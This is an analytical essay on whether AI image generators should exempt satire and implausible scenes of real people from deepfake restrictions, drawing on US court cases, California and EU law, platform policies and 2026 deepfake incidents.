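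Falwell argued that the parody was too outrageous to count as ordinary political caricature. The Court agreed that it was inferior to the great political cartoons, but doubted that any principled standard could separate them, because an "outrageousness" test would let jurors punish whatever offended their tastes. The Court also rejected the publisher's intent to hurt as a test. Thomas Nast's drawings of the corrupt New York politician William "Boss" Tweed were meant to hurt, and the Court thought public debate would have been much poorer without such work.

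Hustler v. Falwell resembles a plausibility rule in protecting what people can't reasonably believe. But under the decision, believability alone doesn't make a parody unlawful. A public figure must also prove that it contains a false statement of fact and that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A plausibility rule, by contrast, restricts a believable picture before anyone publishes it. The decision also limits what governments may punish, and a private company can be stricter. If a user asked for Hustler's outhouse scene as a photograph, a service would have good reason to refuse, because the result would be a sexual image of a real person made without consent.

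The Court accepted the jury's finding without describing the reasonable reader. The Supreme Court of Texas was more explicit in *New Times v. Isaacks* (2004), a case about a newspaper's invented story in which officials jailed a six-year-old over a book report. Some people had believed the story, but the Texas court held that this didn't decide the case, because the test is whether a reader of ordinary intelligence and learning could take the article as fact after considering it as a whole.

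A belief rate, by contrast, measures how many actual people believe a fabrication, including careless ones. Many people believed the implausible Pelosi speeches, yet a court could still decide that a reasonable viewer would not have. Judges have good reason to ignore the careless minority, since otherwise the most gullible readers would determine what everyone else may publish. A service that wants to prevent harm can't ignore them as easily, because Vale is also harmed when careless people believe the bribe happened.

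### California's two election laws

On 17 September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2655 and AB 2839, two election laws on "materially deceptive" media. The term meant digitally created or altered media that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". AB 2655 would have required large online platforms to remove or label such material after someone reported it, if it was likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election. AB 2839 applied to the people who distributed it, and allowed almost anyone who received it to sue them.

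According to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026), written for opponents of the laws, AB 2655 exempted satire and parody but defined neither. AB 2839 exempted them only if they carried a notice that the media had been manipulated for satire or parody.

The laws already excluded parody that no reasonable person would believe, because it didn't look like an authentic record. Both exemptions could therefore matter only for parody that a reasonable person might believe, which is the kind that is hardest to identify as parody with a plausibility test.

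In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", released the video at the centre of the dispute, a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire" and a puppet of the deep state. No candidate would say such things about herself, but the voice sounded like hers. Kohls put the word "parody" in the title. Elon Musk reposted the video the same day, and it gained more than 100 million views. Newsom said it should be illegal. Kohls sued minutes after Newsom signed the laws, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

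In August 2025 Judge John Mendez ruled against both laws. He rejected AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from being treated as the publisher of their users' posts. In its *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California has a compelling interest in regulating them. But it found that AB 2839 restricted far too much protected speech, and that the state hadn't shown why narrower measures would fail.

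California argued that its law didn't threaten Kohls because parody doesn't purport to be an authentic record. The court replied that ordinary people had mistaken the challengers' satirical videos for real ones. The state itself had argued in 2024 that a voter could have concluded the Harris video was real. At the 2025 hearing, its lawyer took no position on whether the law covered that video, which the court treated as a sign that the law was too vague. An image service will struggle to classify a new request in a few seconds if a state's lawyers can't classify the best-known example after a year of litigation.

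The required notice was so large that it would often have filled the screen, and the court held that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". That reasoning is convincing for a full-screen notice but less so for a small one, since Hustler's small print left its parody intact. But the court didn't think dropping the size requirement would save the law. Satirists would still have needed a label, while someone who made a humourless fake to deceive people would not.

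The court also preferred fact-checking and counter-speech to restriction. It cited expert evidence that Community Notes, which lets X's users add corrections to posts, already works at scale. But in the experiment on Pelosi and Buma, a fact-check did nothing to repair their reputations.

The court also objected that AB 2839 punished deceptive media that could harm a candidate but left flattering media alone, which it called viewpoint discrimination. A rule based only on plausibility avoids this bias because it restricts a believable picture of Vale rescuing a child as well as one of Vale taking cash. A rule that also weighs the damage to the person shown brings the bias back. A private company may accept that, but it should know that its policy will then do more to protect politicians from attacks than to protect voters from propaganda.

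The order on AB 2839 protects only the named challengers from enforcement. The state appealed the ruling on AB 2655 on 19 September 2025, and both sides filed briefs in early 2026. That appeal appears to be pending. In March the challengers' lawyers said they knew of no related case in the appeals court, which suggests that California did not appeal the ruling on AB 2839.

Courts have continued to resist such laws. In September 2026 a federal judge found that Montana's requirement for disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content was probably unconstitutional (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). The judge sided with a political action committee accused of breaking the law (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). Laws that survive may still have little effect. *Questions over AI campaign parodies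 rise as regulations struggle to control it* (Jackson, 2026) suggests that regulation in Michigan and other states may not change what people see.

### A lighter label in Europe and a vanished clause on X

The European Union gives satire a lighter disclosure duty instead of a full exemption. Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires people and organisations that use AI to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. If the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, they need only disclose that such content exists, in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". A film could do this in its credits. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems but not this duty.

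The Act defines a deepfake partly by whether it would falsely appear authentic or truthful to a person, so the dragon picture may fall outside the duty altogether. The lighter duty therefore matters most for works that are evidently satire as a whole but look authentic out of context. It avoids the worst feature of California's notice, but whether a work qualifies depends on who finds the satire evident. The Act also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, which includes many who make joke pictures of politicians.

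X used to have a clause much like a plausibility test. Its *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023) generally allowed memes, satire and cartoons as long as they did not cause "significant confusion about the authenticity of the media". Under that wording, a satirist could lose protection because other people misunderstood the joke.

That clause is missing from X's *Authenticity* policy (2025), which replaced the older one. The new policy prohibits seriously misleading media "shared as authentic" and allows people to share manipulated media "in non-deceptive ways". Yet in its *California Terms of Service Report*, X told the state that it had merged its older policies without removing or changing any of their language. Under the new wording, the test depends less on whether viewers are confused and more on how the person posting presents the picture. The envelope scene should therefore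 be allowed when someone openly posts it as a joke, but not when someone reposts it as news.

That is fairer to the satirist, but an image service can't do the same, because it decides before anyone posts the picture. X also requires parody accounts to carry a label and to put a word such as "parody" or "fake" in the account name. The label and account name don't stay with a picture that somebody saves and posts elsewhere.

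### Believable jokes and unbelievable insults

Some of the best-known satire depends on briefly fooling its audience. Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729) starts as a sober pamphlet about poverty in Ireland, complete with calculations, before recommending that the poor sell their babies as food. In 2022 the satirical newspaper *The Onion* defended this technique in a US Supreme Court brief supporting an Ohio man whom police had arrested over a Facebook page that parodied their department. The newspaper argued that parody works by imitating its target closely enough to fool people at first, and that a disclaimer would ruin the effect. The Court declined to hear the case.

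In December 2004, on the twentieth anniversary of the Bhopal gas disaster in India, one of the Yes Men, a pair of activists, posed as a Dow Chemical spokesman on BBC World. He announced that the company would accept full responsibility and pay victims billions of dollars. The point was that Dow could have done this but had not. Nothing in the broadcast revealed the hoax, so survivors who saw it had reason to believe that help was coming, and Dow had to deny the announcement.

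A believable photograph carries some of the same risk. Swift's readers discover the joke after a few paragraphs, but a photograph has to show it in some detail of the scene or rely on a caption, which the next person to share it may remove. Believable satire is therefore more dangerous as a photograph than as an essay, so an image service has some reason to be stricter about it than a publisher of prose.

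Still, a plausibility rule would reject some satire that deserves consideration. Suppose Vale has voted to end free school meals, and a user asks for a photorealistic picture of Vale at a school, smiling for the cameras while handing a child an empty lunchbox. The joke is about the vote and politicians' love of publicity, and it works because the scene looks like a real photo opportunity. The rule would restrict the picture because that same realism would lead some viewers to believe it.

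The opposite error is to treat an insult as satire because nobody could believe it. Suppose a user uploads a photo of a colleague and asks for a realistic picture of her as a pig eating from a trough, to send round the office. The rule would allow this because the event is impossible, but the picture is bullying. Another user might ask for a picture of a Black senator as an ape. This is also impossible, and it repeats an old racist insult that does harm without deceiving anyone.

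| Request | Believable? | What it is | Plausibility rule | Right result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vale on a dragon | no | satire | make | yes |
| Vale with an empty lunchbox | yes | satire | restrict | no |
| Vale taking an envelope, for a smear | yes | deception | restrict | yes |
| A colleague as a pig | no | bullying | make | no |

Even a model that judged plausibility perfectly would make both mistakes, refusing the lunchbox image and drawing the pig. The rule depends on whether people would believe an image, which doesn't determine whether the image is satire or abuse.

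We can't tell whether a picture is satire from what its maker calls it, either. Wack and colleagues note that people who make foefakes, which are unflattering and obviously unreal, often call them satire. The label appeals to anyone who wants to attack an opponent. In autumn 2025, about a year after signing the two California laws, Newsom made a foefake about Trump's renovation of the White House ballroom.

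Absurdity also doesn't guarantee that everybody gets the joke. *The Babylon Bee*, a satirical site that joined Kohls's lawsuit, once ran the headline "Ninth Circuit Court Overturns Death of Ruth Bader Ginsburg". According to Alliance Defending Freedom, the fact-checking site Snopes consulted 15 sources before concluding that the story had no basis in fact. The lawyers offer this as proof of how good the satire is. Snopes may have checked the story only because readers had asked about it, but even that would suggest that an impossible claim can leave some people unsure.

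### What the service knows about the user's purpose

Before anyone shares the picture, an image service has a little evidence about intent from the request, the earlier conversation and any photo the user uploads. If the user asks for a grainy phone picture "so that people think it leaked", the user clearly wants to deceive people. A request for a fake news banner or for help removing a watermark is also suspicious, though a film-maker could want the banner. If the user has asked for twenty humiliating pictures of the same private person, the pattern matters more than the wording of any one request.

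Evidence of bad intent is more reliable than evidence of good intent. Few users would falsely say they want to deceive people, but anyone planning a smear can type "this is for my satire blog". The service can't check whether the blog exists, or whether the picture will appear there with a caption that explains the joke.

An image model also cannot learn from the user what later sharers will do with a picture, which was the problem with Justin T. Brown's fabricated pictures of politicians cheating. The user's intent therefore helps to decide whether they deserve blame, but it is a much weaker guide to how many people the picture will eventually fool.

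The test from *Hustler* doesn't solve this. It depends on whether the publisher knew that a factual statement was false, and nearly everyone who asks a model to invent a scene, including every satirist, knows it is invented. A satirist differs from a liar in not presenting the invention as fact, but neither has presented it yet when they make the request.

### Three ways to build the exemption

The simplest design exempts only implausible scenes. The service can apply it from the description alone, without deciding whether a joke is good or the user is honest. This design allows the dragon image and blocks the envelope image. But it also allows implausible images meant to harass, so the service needs a separate rule against harassment. And it blocks satire that uses believable scenes, so those satirists have to use a cartoon or another tool.

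A service could instead exempt anything that the user declares to be satire, provided that the picture carries a visible mark. This would allow the lunchbox picture, and the company would not have to rule on humour. A mark in one corner would also damage the joke much less than California's full-screen notice. But a liar can easily make the same declaration, and the next person can crop out the mark. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment suggests that even an intact mark would only partly remedy a scene like the bribe. The mark would not help the victim of the pig picture, whose colleagues already know that it is fake.

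The most demanding design tests both the target and the message. The person shown must hold public power, and the picture must comment on something that person has done. The lunchbox picture passes both tests, and the picture of the colleague fails both. The message can also matter more than the likeness. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove a deepfake of a local politician because it contained hate speech against refugees. Most of the people the video attacked didn't appear in it.

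| | Dragon | Lunchbox | Envelope, declared satire | Colleague as a pig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt implausible scenes | make | restrict | restrict | make |
| Exempt declared satire | make with a mark | make with a mark | make with a mark | make with a mark |
| Judge target and message | make | make | depends on Vale's record | refuse |

Judging the message gives the company the kind of power that the Supreme Court would not give to jurors. It is easy to call a joke "outrageous" or "pointless" when one dislikes it. Irony makes the message harder to judge because satirists often state the view they oppose. A filter that took *A Modest Proposal* literally would classify it as an argument for eating children. Someone could fabricate a clip of a politician giving a hateful speech to spread the hatred or to mock the politician for it, and the two clips might be identical.

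A service can limit this power by asking narrow questions. It could refuse pictures that degrade private people, sexualise anyone without consent, or demean people by race or religion, whether or not the scene is believable. For other requests about public figures, it could make impossible scenes freely. If a believable scene exaggerates a politician's known conduct, the service could add a visible mark. If the scene invents a new accusation, such as the bribe, the service could draw it as a cartoon.

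The last distinction comes from libel law, which treats ridicule more leniently than a false statement of fact. It would permit the lunchbox picture if it carried a mark, because Vale did vote against school meals, but it would still block the photorealistic envelope picture. Some viewers would mistake the lunchbox scene for a real event, but they would learn something roughly true about Vale's politics. If Vale had voted to keep the meals, the same picture would be a smear, so the service can't apply this exemption without knowing how Vale voted.

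## News, reputation and what is known about the person

Plausibility, like satire, depends on facts about the person, and the news can change those facts within hours.

News about a person can greatly change what viewers should conclude from the same picture. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 1% chance that Vale has taken a bribe in a car park, and suppose a picture like scene B is ten times as likely to turn up if the bribe happened as if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the viewer should put the chance at about 9% after seeing the picture. Now suppose prosecutors charge Vale with corruption, and a second viewer, who has heard the news, starts from 20%. The same picture should take that viewer to about 71%.

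The numbers are invented and few people reason this carefully, but the example shows that a fabrication can become more plausible after a service has approved it. If the service approves scene B as far-fetched in March and the charges come in April, the picture is still online, and many more people will believe it.

### A T-shirt in the week of a divorce

On 6 October 2026 the actress Mia Goth filed for divorce from the actor Shia LaBeouf. Within days, an Instagram account called @miagoth_ posted an AI-generated picture of her in a T-shirt that read "My Ex Is My Biggest Fan". Goth doesn't use social media, but a number of news outlets treated the picture as her comment on LaBeouf, according to Bryant's *Mia Goth Calls Out Instagram for Allowing AI Images of Her* (2026). The picture got a couple of hundred thousand likes, according to The A.V. Club's *Mia Goth would like to know why Instagram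 allows AI Mia Goth*.

A month earlier, the slogan would not have referred to any news. After the filing, it was the sort of joke people might expect from someone newly single. Anyone reviewing the request in September could reasonably have called it harmless.

The timing wasn't the only reason people believed the picture. The account called itself a fan page, but it had a blue verification tick and more than a million followers, according to *Mia Goth's Rep Slams Instagram Over Viral AI-Generated Photo* (Stern, 2026), which summarizes The Verge's original report. Some viewers may have trusted the tick without thinking much about the shirt. Others could have rejected the post because of something they knew about Goth herself, that she avoids social media.

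A fake image can be believable because it fits mundane facts about the people in it. In July 2026 an AI picture showed the actors Ryan Gosling and Johnny Depp walking together through the crowd at Comic-Con, a fan convention in San Diego. Trujillo (2026), in *Eva Mendes exposes fake AI Ryan Gosling and Johnny Depp Comic-Con photo*, explains that both men had been there that week, but on different days. A viewer would have needed to know their schedules to spot the mistake.

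### Five politicians and Jeffrey Epstein

On 30 January 2026 the US Justice Department released more than three million pages of files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender who died in jail in 2019. Days later NewsGuard, the company that tracks disinformation, asked three image generators for pictures of Epstein with five politicians. The scenes included parties, a private jet and a beach. AFP's *AI tools fabricate Epstein images 'in seconds,' study says* (2026) gives the results:

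| | Donald Trump | Netanyahu, Macron, Zelensky and Starmer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | made | made all four |
| Gemini | refused | made all four |
| ChatGPT | refused | refused all four |

Gemini's results are what a plausibility rule would produce. Olson wrote for NewsGuard in 2025 that Trump appears with Epstein in genuine photographs from several social events and flew on Epstein's jet, but had never been charged in connection with the case. Another picture of the two men is therefore easy to believe. By contrast, Nilsson-Julien and Paternoster (2026) report in *From Mamdani to Farage* that there is no evidence Emmanuel Macron ever communicated with Epstein directly.

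But other rules would produce the same results. Google could have blocked Trump by name, as Midjourney did with Trump and Joe Biden before the 2024 election. Such a block seems unlikely, because in another audit NewsGuard found that Google's Nano Banana Pro model produced public figures, including Trump, for all nine prompts that asked for them. Google could also have blocked images of Trump with Epstein after earlier fakes spread.

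A child-safety filter might also explain Gemini's refusal. Grok's picture of Trump and Epstein surrounded them with young girls. If Gemini received a request for the same scene, it could have refused because of the girls, regardless of Trump's history. ChatGPT gave a similar reason for its own refusals, that it couldn't show real people in "scenarios that imply sexual abuse", though a consent rule would also have led ChatGPT to refuse all five. Filters can also be inconsistent, so a single refusal may be chance.

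These explanations can't be separated using this test, because Trump differs from the other four in several ways. He has a record with Epstein, he is the US president, and the scene requested for him may have been different. NewsGuard wanted to know how easily people could make such fakes, and the test was good enough for that.

Despite ChatGPT's refusals, someone soon used OpenAI's tools to make a fake photograph of Epstein with Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The image appeared on X in September 2026 with made-up case and document numbers. Tereszcuk (2026), in *Fact Check*, reports that it carried a watermark from OpenAI's tools. The user may have found a wording that the filters missed, or the filters may have changed.

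Seven fake images linking politicians to Epstein drew more than 21 million views on X alone, according to NewsGuard figures in AFP's *AI, manipulated images falsely link some US politicians with Epstein* (2026). The Labour Party group in Wrexham, Wales, shared and later deleted a fake picture of Epstein with Nigel Farage, the leader of the rival party Reform UK. No reports show that the two ever met. The group's members presumably found the picture easier to believe than Farage's supporters did.

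Real disclosures help fakes pass as genuine because people are expecting new pictures. In December 2025, users passed off fake Polaroids of Trump and Epstein with young women as part of a congressional committee's real release, according to PolitiFact's *These images of shirtless President Donald Trump and Jeffrey Epstein*.

### Events that only informed viewers can rule out

The best-known fakes from early 2026 showed Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, as a small child with his mother, the film-maker Mira Nair, and Jeffrey Epstein. They came from a parody account on X. Many users posted them beside a genuine email from the Epstein files, in which a publicist told Epstein about a party for one of Nair's films at the home of his associate Ghislaine Maxwell. The party was in October 2009, when Mamdani was 17, so he could not have been there as a small child.

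The account's owner had apparently made Mamdani a baby as a safeguard. "I purposefully made him a baby," the account posted after the pictures went viral. But the email was real and easy to find, and the picture doesn't show Mamdani's age or the date of the party. A viewer has to know both and work out how old he was at the time to see the contradiction.

A picture of Epstein walking through Tel Aviv is a similar case. He had been dead for more than six years, so the event was impossible. *Was Jeffrey Epstein recently spotted in Tel Aviv?* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that the image first appeared in a Reddit forum for AI pictures and that the original had the logo of Google's Gemini. A cropped copy then circulated as proof that he was alive. One post making this claim had more than five million views, according to DW's *Fact check* (2026). Some viewers must have laughed at it, but anyone who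 already doubted the official account of Epstein's death had no reason to find the picture absurd.

These cases weaken the idea that impossible scenes are safe. Any viewer can tell that a picture with a dragon in it is invented, but if a picture shows a man at the wrong age or alive after his death, only viewers who know and accept the facts can tell that it is false.

### Invented scenes around real words

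In 2026, several AI-made ads targeted James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for a US Senate seat in Texas, using things he had really said. Tuquero (2026) compares the ads with the record in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*.

The plainest example was a March video from the National Republican Senatorial Committee that showed a lifelike Talarico reading out posts he had written on X. He had never recorded the readings, but the scene was highly plausible because the words were his own. Viewers who took the video for real would be right about what Talarico had written but wrong about how he delivered it. His tone and expression were invented, and those can make a sincere remark sound smug.

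A conservative group, Citizens for Sanity, went further with six ads that together got about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook. In one, Talarico sweeps the ground in front of a border fence and rolls out a mat that reads "Everybody is welcome", while men with tattoos and guns cheer. Talarico had compared the border to a porch that needs a "giant welcome mat" but also a locked door, which the ad left out.

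Most viewers probably realised that Talarico had never unrolled a mat for armed men. They could still conclude that he wanted an open border, and those who half remembered the quotation would have had some reason to think so. The ad shows an implausible event but implies a claim that is plausible and misleading. A rule based only on the event's plausibility would allow this ad and restrict the more accurate one, in which Talarico reads his own posts.

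The satire exemption is lenient toward exaggerations of known conduct, so the service would have to decide whether the mat exaggerates Talarico's position or reverses it. The answer depends on the second half of his sentence. A model that had learned only the clipped version, which his opponents often repeated, would probably classify the ad as fair comment.

### When the public gains from a picture

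Some pictures are worth making despite the risk. *Newsworthiness* is the value to the public of seeing an image, weighed against the harm it may do. Meta's newsworthiness allowance lets the company keep up a post that breaks its rules if the public interest outweighs the risk of harm. Meta considers, among other things, whether the country is at war or holding an election, whether the post concerns government, and whether the press is free.

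The Oversight Board's leading decisions on Meta's newsworthiness allowance concern genuine recordings. In 2021 the Board told Meta to restore a video of a protest in Colombia in which demonstrators used a slur against the president, because the footage's political value outweighed the harm. In 2023 it agreed that a video of Armenian prisoners of war should stay up behind a warning screen. Meta's rules normally protect prisoners' identities, but this video might have been evidence of war crimes.

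The Board also thinks the allowance works badly at scale. In a 2022 case about footage of a gravely injured civilian in Sudan, it agreed that the video should stay up but found the allowance too vague and too rarely used to deal with such posts. Meta recorded using it only 68 times in the year to June 2022.

An image service can't adopt this rule unchanged. The prisoners' video was valuable because a camera had recorded real people, and a generated picture of the same scene wouldn't be evidence of anything. A service also has to answer every request within seconds, so it can't send the hard ones to a committee. The value of explanation does carry over, since a picture can help people understand an event that no camera recorded.

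Suppose a court convicts Vale of taking cash in a car park, on the word of two witnesses, and a news programme asks for scene B as the judgment describes it. Strictly, this picture isn't a fabrication, because the event happened. But the conviction has also made the scene more plausible. A rule that restricts images more firmly the more believable they are would therefore restrict this one more than before the trial, and would generally make events harder to illustrate as the evidence for them got stronger.

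The formula for expected deception suggests a solution. Viewers who mistake the reconstruction for a photograph correctly believe that the bribe happened but wrongly believe that someone photographed it. That error matters because a supposed photograph could sway an appeal or count as extra proof, but it harms Vale far less than a false accusation would. A service could therefore permit reconstructions of well-documented events if they carry a visible mark and don't include features that imitate evidence, such as a security camera's time stamp.

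It would also have to check that the picture adds nothing important to the record, as the Epstein fakes show. DW traced one viral video to a genuine photograph of Trump and Epstein at a fashion event in 1997. Someone had animated the photograph and inserted children who were never there. Another clip added children to real NBC footage of the two men at Trump's Florida club. A user could describe either clip as a reconstruction of a documented party, and that would be true except for the children, who are the harmful part of the fake.

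Even an honest reconstruction invents details, such as Vale's expression or the thickness of the envelope. Editors have little need for a reconstruction when a real photograph exists. It has the most public value when there is no photograph, which is also when viewers have nothing to compare it with.

A picture isn't newsworthy just because its subject is in the news. The Goth picture was topical, but the public learned nothing true from it. If a service relaxed its rules for any subject in the headlines, it would be relaxing them when fakes about that subject were most believable.

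### More protection for a bad reputation

Critics of the plausibility rule can point out that it gives more protection to people who are already under suspicion. If the service refuses to show Vale taking a bribe but draws the same scene with Senator Oakes, who has a clean reputation, Oakes has done nothing to deserve the weaker protection.

The usual defence is that the rule is meant to protect viewers from false beliefs, not to reward anyone. A person with a bad reputation is also more exposed, because people will believe almost anything that fits it. Real photographs of Trump with Epstein exist, but an invented scene with children is still false.

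That defence is right about Vale but doesn't help Oakes. Suppose 40% of viewers would believe the picture of Vale, and each would lower their opinion of the senator by one point on some scale. Only 10% would believe the picture of Oakes, but each would lower their opinion by five points, because Oakes had the better reputation to begin with. With these invented figures, Vale would lose 0.4 points on average and Oakes 0.5, so the rule protects the senator who would lose less.

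A better version would judge the type of event before the person. Politicians do sometimes take bribes, so the service would restrict a photorealistic bribe for every politician. It would use facts about an individual only to add restrictions. This would protect Oakes, and nobody could learn the company's opinion of Vale by comparing refusals. In NewsGuard's test, the service would have refused the requests for all five politicians, as ChatGPT did. However, it would also refuse more pictures that hardly anyone would have believed.

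### People without a public record

Most people have no voting record or news coverage against which to check an image. If a user uploads a photo of a colleague and asks for a picture of him asleep at his desk with a bottle of whisky, the service has no way to find out whether he drinks. His workmates, who are the audience that matters, know whether he does, or think they do.

The service can fall back on general knowledge, but nearly every ordinary scene is plausible by that standard, since people do drink, shoplift and kiss someone other than their spouse. A plausibility rule would then restrict almost any realistic picture that could embarrass a private person. That would be close to requiring the person's consent, which is an acceptable default for people without public power.

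This default still leaves gaps, because the harm can depend on facts the service cannot know. In August 2026, fake posts claimed that the British actress Lisa Riley was pregnant. The posts particularly distressed her because of her struggles with fertility, according to a summary in OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Pregnancy Posts Cause Harm to Actress Lisa Riley* (2026). Riley had spoken publicly about those struggles, so a careful check could have found them. If a colleague of the user had told only her friends about similar struggles, the service would have no way to tell that a picture of her pregnant could hurt her.

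Private people can also become famous overnight without choosing to. On 7 January 2026, an immigration officer in Minneapolis shot and killed a woman named Good. Indicator found more than 20 AI videos that impersonated her, including one in which she joked about her own death. Nobody could mistake that video for a real recording, so a plausibility rule would allow it, but knowing it was fake would not help her family. Only a rule against degrading private people, alive or dead, would have stopped it.

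Believable pictures can wrong private people too, without misrepresenting what they did. Ars Technica's *Women sue the men who used their Instagram feeds* (2026) reports that an Arizona woman, identified in court papers as MG, is suing over the use of her Instagram feed to create an AI porn influencer. She used to post pictures of herself at Pilates or having a drink with friends. A service judging such a request would need to know whether she had agreed, and knowing more about her life wouldn't help.

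### True events that sound false

An AI model's training data stops at some date. If Vale switched parties yesterday, a model trained before then may classify a picture of Vale speaking at the other party's rally as implausible and generate it freely. Viewers who have heard the news will find the scene natural, so an invented speech or handshake at that rally could fool them. A plausibility rule that relies on outdated knowledge tends to be too permissive when the news is surprising.

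There is some evidence that AI systems struggle with recent events. In 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began testing several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT on the claims it was checking. Some of the models misidentified footage from elsewhere as coming from Iran or Israel, and accepted AI-generated political banners as real. Full Fact concluded that the models were not reliable for checking claims, especially in breaking news. NewsGuard found that leading detection tools, which examine the picture instead of the event, often label authentic images as fake. Neither test involved deciding whether to generate an image, but a safety monitor would need the same kind of judgement.

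A service can reduce the problem by looking up current facts during the check. It can also rely less on facts that change by exempting only scenes that are visibly impossible. A senator riding a dragon would qualify because no news could make that scene possible, whereas news could make a senator's appearance at the opposing party's rally plausible. The images of Mamdani as a baby and of a living Epstein would not qualify, because viewers needed outside knowledge to reject them.

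This narrower exemption loses some of the plausibility rule's appeal. If Vale is a lifelong vegetarian, a photorealistic picture of Vale eating a steak would no longer be implausible enough to qualify, even if Vale's friends found it funny.

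## Whether software can judge plausibility

Someone who knows Senator Vale could tell that the dragon image is harmless and the envelope image isn't. An image service needs software that can make the same judgement in seconds about anyone a user names. The closest evidence on whether software can do this comes from related tasks, such as predicting which posts people believe and checking whether photographs are real.

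### Seven steps from request to decision

Breaking the judgement into steps shows where software could go wrong. The figures in this example are invented. Step 4 is an estimate of how many people would believe a convincing photograph of the event if they saw it without context.

| Step | Works from | A: dragon | B: envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the person | prompt, uploaded photo | Vale, a senator | Vale, a senator |
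| 2. Describe the event | prompt, finished picture | rides a dragon over the capitol | takes cash from a stranger |
| 3. Look up current facts | news, public records | nothing relevant | no charges, some questions about donors |
| 4. Estimate belief | steps 1 to 3, surveys | 1% in every group | supporters 15%, strangers 35%, opponents 60% |
| 5. Estimate photorealism | finished picture | high | high |
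| 6. Allow for context loss | data on past sharing | 30% see it without context | 30% see it without context |
| 7. Weigh severity | the written policy | damage 1 out of 10 | damage 8 out of 10 |

If supporters and opponents each make up 30% of the audience and strangers the other 40%, the overall belief rate for the envelope is 36.5%. Multiplying context loss, belief and damage gives about 0.88 for the envelope and 0.003 for the dragon, so the envelope scores almost 300 times as high. If the true belief rate for the envelope were only 5%, its score would still be 40 times the dragon's.

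Identifying a person is easy when the prompt contains a full name, but harder when the software has only a face. In a chatbot test described in CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), most of the models mistook Pope Leo in a photograph for one of his predecessors. After an error like this, the software judges whether the event is plausible using the wrong person's record.

Software that relies on the user's description can misjudge an image because users may leave out the incriminating part. A prompt for "Vale in a car park, accepting a thick envelope" mentions neither cash nor bribery, so the software has to predict what viewers will infer.

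Looking up current facts helps only if the sources are sound. Full Fact found that one Gemini model falsely said King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. After Full Fact published a check on a story about Zohran Mamdani, Grok corrected its first mistake but made another by saying he wasn't the mayor of New York. When a Russia-linked fake video accused James Talarico of misconduct, AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated some of its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. If somebody planted a similar story about Vale, the lookup would make the bribe seem more plausible and the service would restrict the picture more, which is the safer mistake. But if the service permits labelled reconstructions of documented events, it could accept the planted story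 as documentation.

Photorealism may matter less than it seems, because most pictures in a photographic style will pass for photographs. In recent studies, people did only slightly better than guessing at telling real images from generated ones, according to *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025). The software should judge only the style. The measure from Kamali and colleagues also depends on plausibility, so using it would count the dragon's implausibility twice.

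Nobody can know in advance how widely a picture will spread without its caption. But if the service assumes that every picture loses its context at the same rate, that rate affects only where the service should set its limit, not which of two scenes scores higher.

The last step multiplies severity by the belief rate, so it would wrongly allow a humiliating picture that almost nobody believes is real. The nude of Vale therefore needs a separate rule that ignores the score.

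If each of the seven steps were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all seven would be right only about 70% of the time. Most of these errors wouldn't matter for the dragon scene, since nobody would believe it even if the software misidentified the senator or relied on last year's news. Visibly impossible scenes are therefore the easiest for software to judge, which is another reason to limit the exemption to them.

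### What makes a scene implausible

Software needs different knowledge to judge different kinds of implausibility. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024), a guide for the general public, lists four kinds of "sociocultural implausibilities".

| Kind | Example from the guide | What software needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely scenario | Barack Obama and Joe Biden in bright pink suits | the people's habits and views |
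| Inappropriate situation | bathing suits at a funeral | how people behave on such occasions |
| Violation of a cultural norm | colleagues hugging in Japan | local customs |
| Historical inaccuracy | John F. Kennedy under arrest | the historical record |

The guide warns that unlikely things do happen and includes real photographs as examples. One shows a man with a wild bear. Another shows Trump among police officers at a Manhattan courthouse, and the guide sets it beside the fake 2023 picture of his arrest. Software trained in 2023 to treat such a scene as implausible would have been out of date a year later.

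The guide treats these oddities as clues that a picture is fake, and many of them were accidents. One generator dressed the spectators at a baseball game in full team uniform, presumably without being asked to. Newer generators should make fewer of these mistakes, partly because some can search the web before making an image. Only the implausibility that a user asks for matters for a plausibility rule.

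The list needs two changes for that purpose. First, it needs a category for visibly impossible events, which would cover the dragon, because its physics category covers only errors in shadows, reflections and perspective. Second, it should separate historical inaccuracies that almost everyone would notice, such as George Washington with the wrong face, from those that few people would notice, such as Mamdani being too old to be the small child in the Epstein picture.

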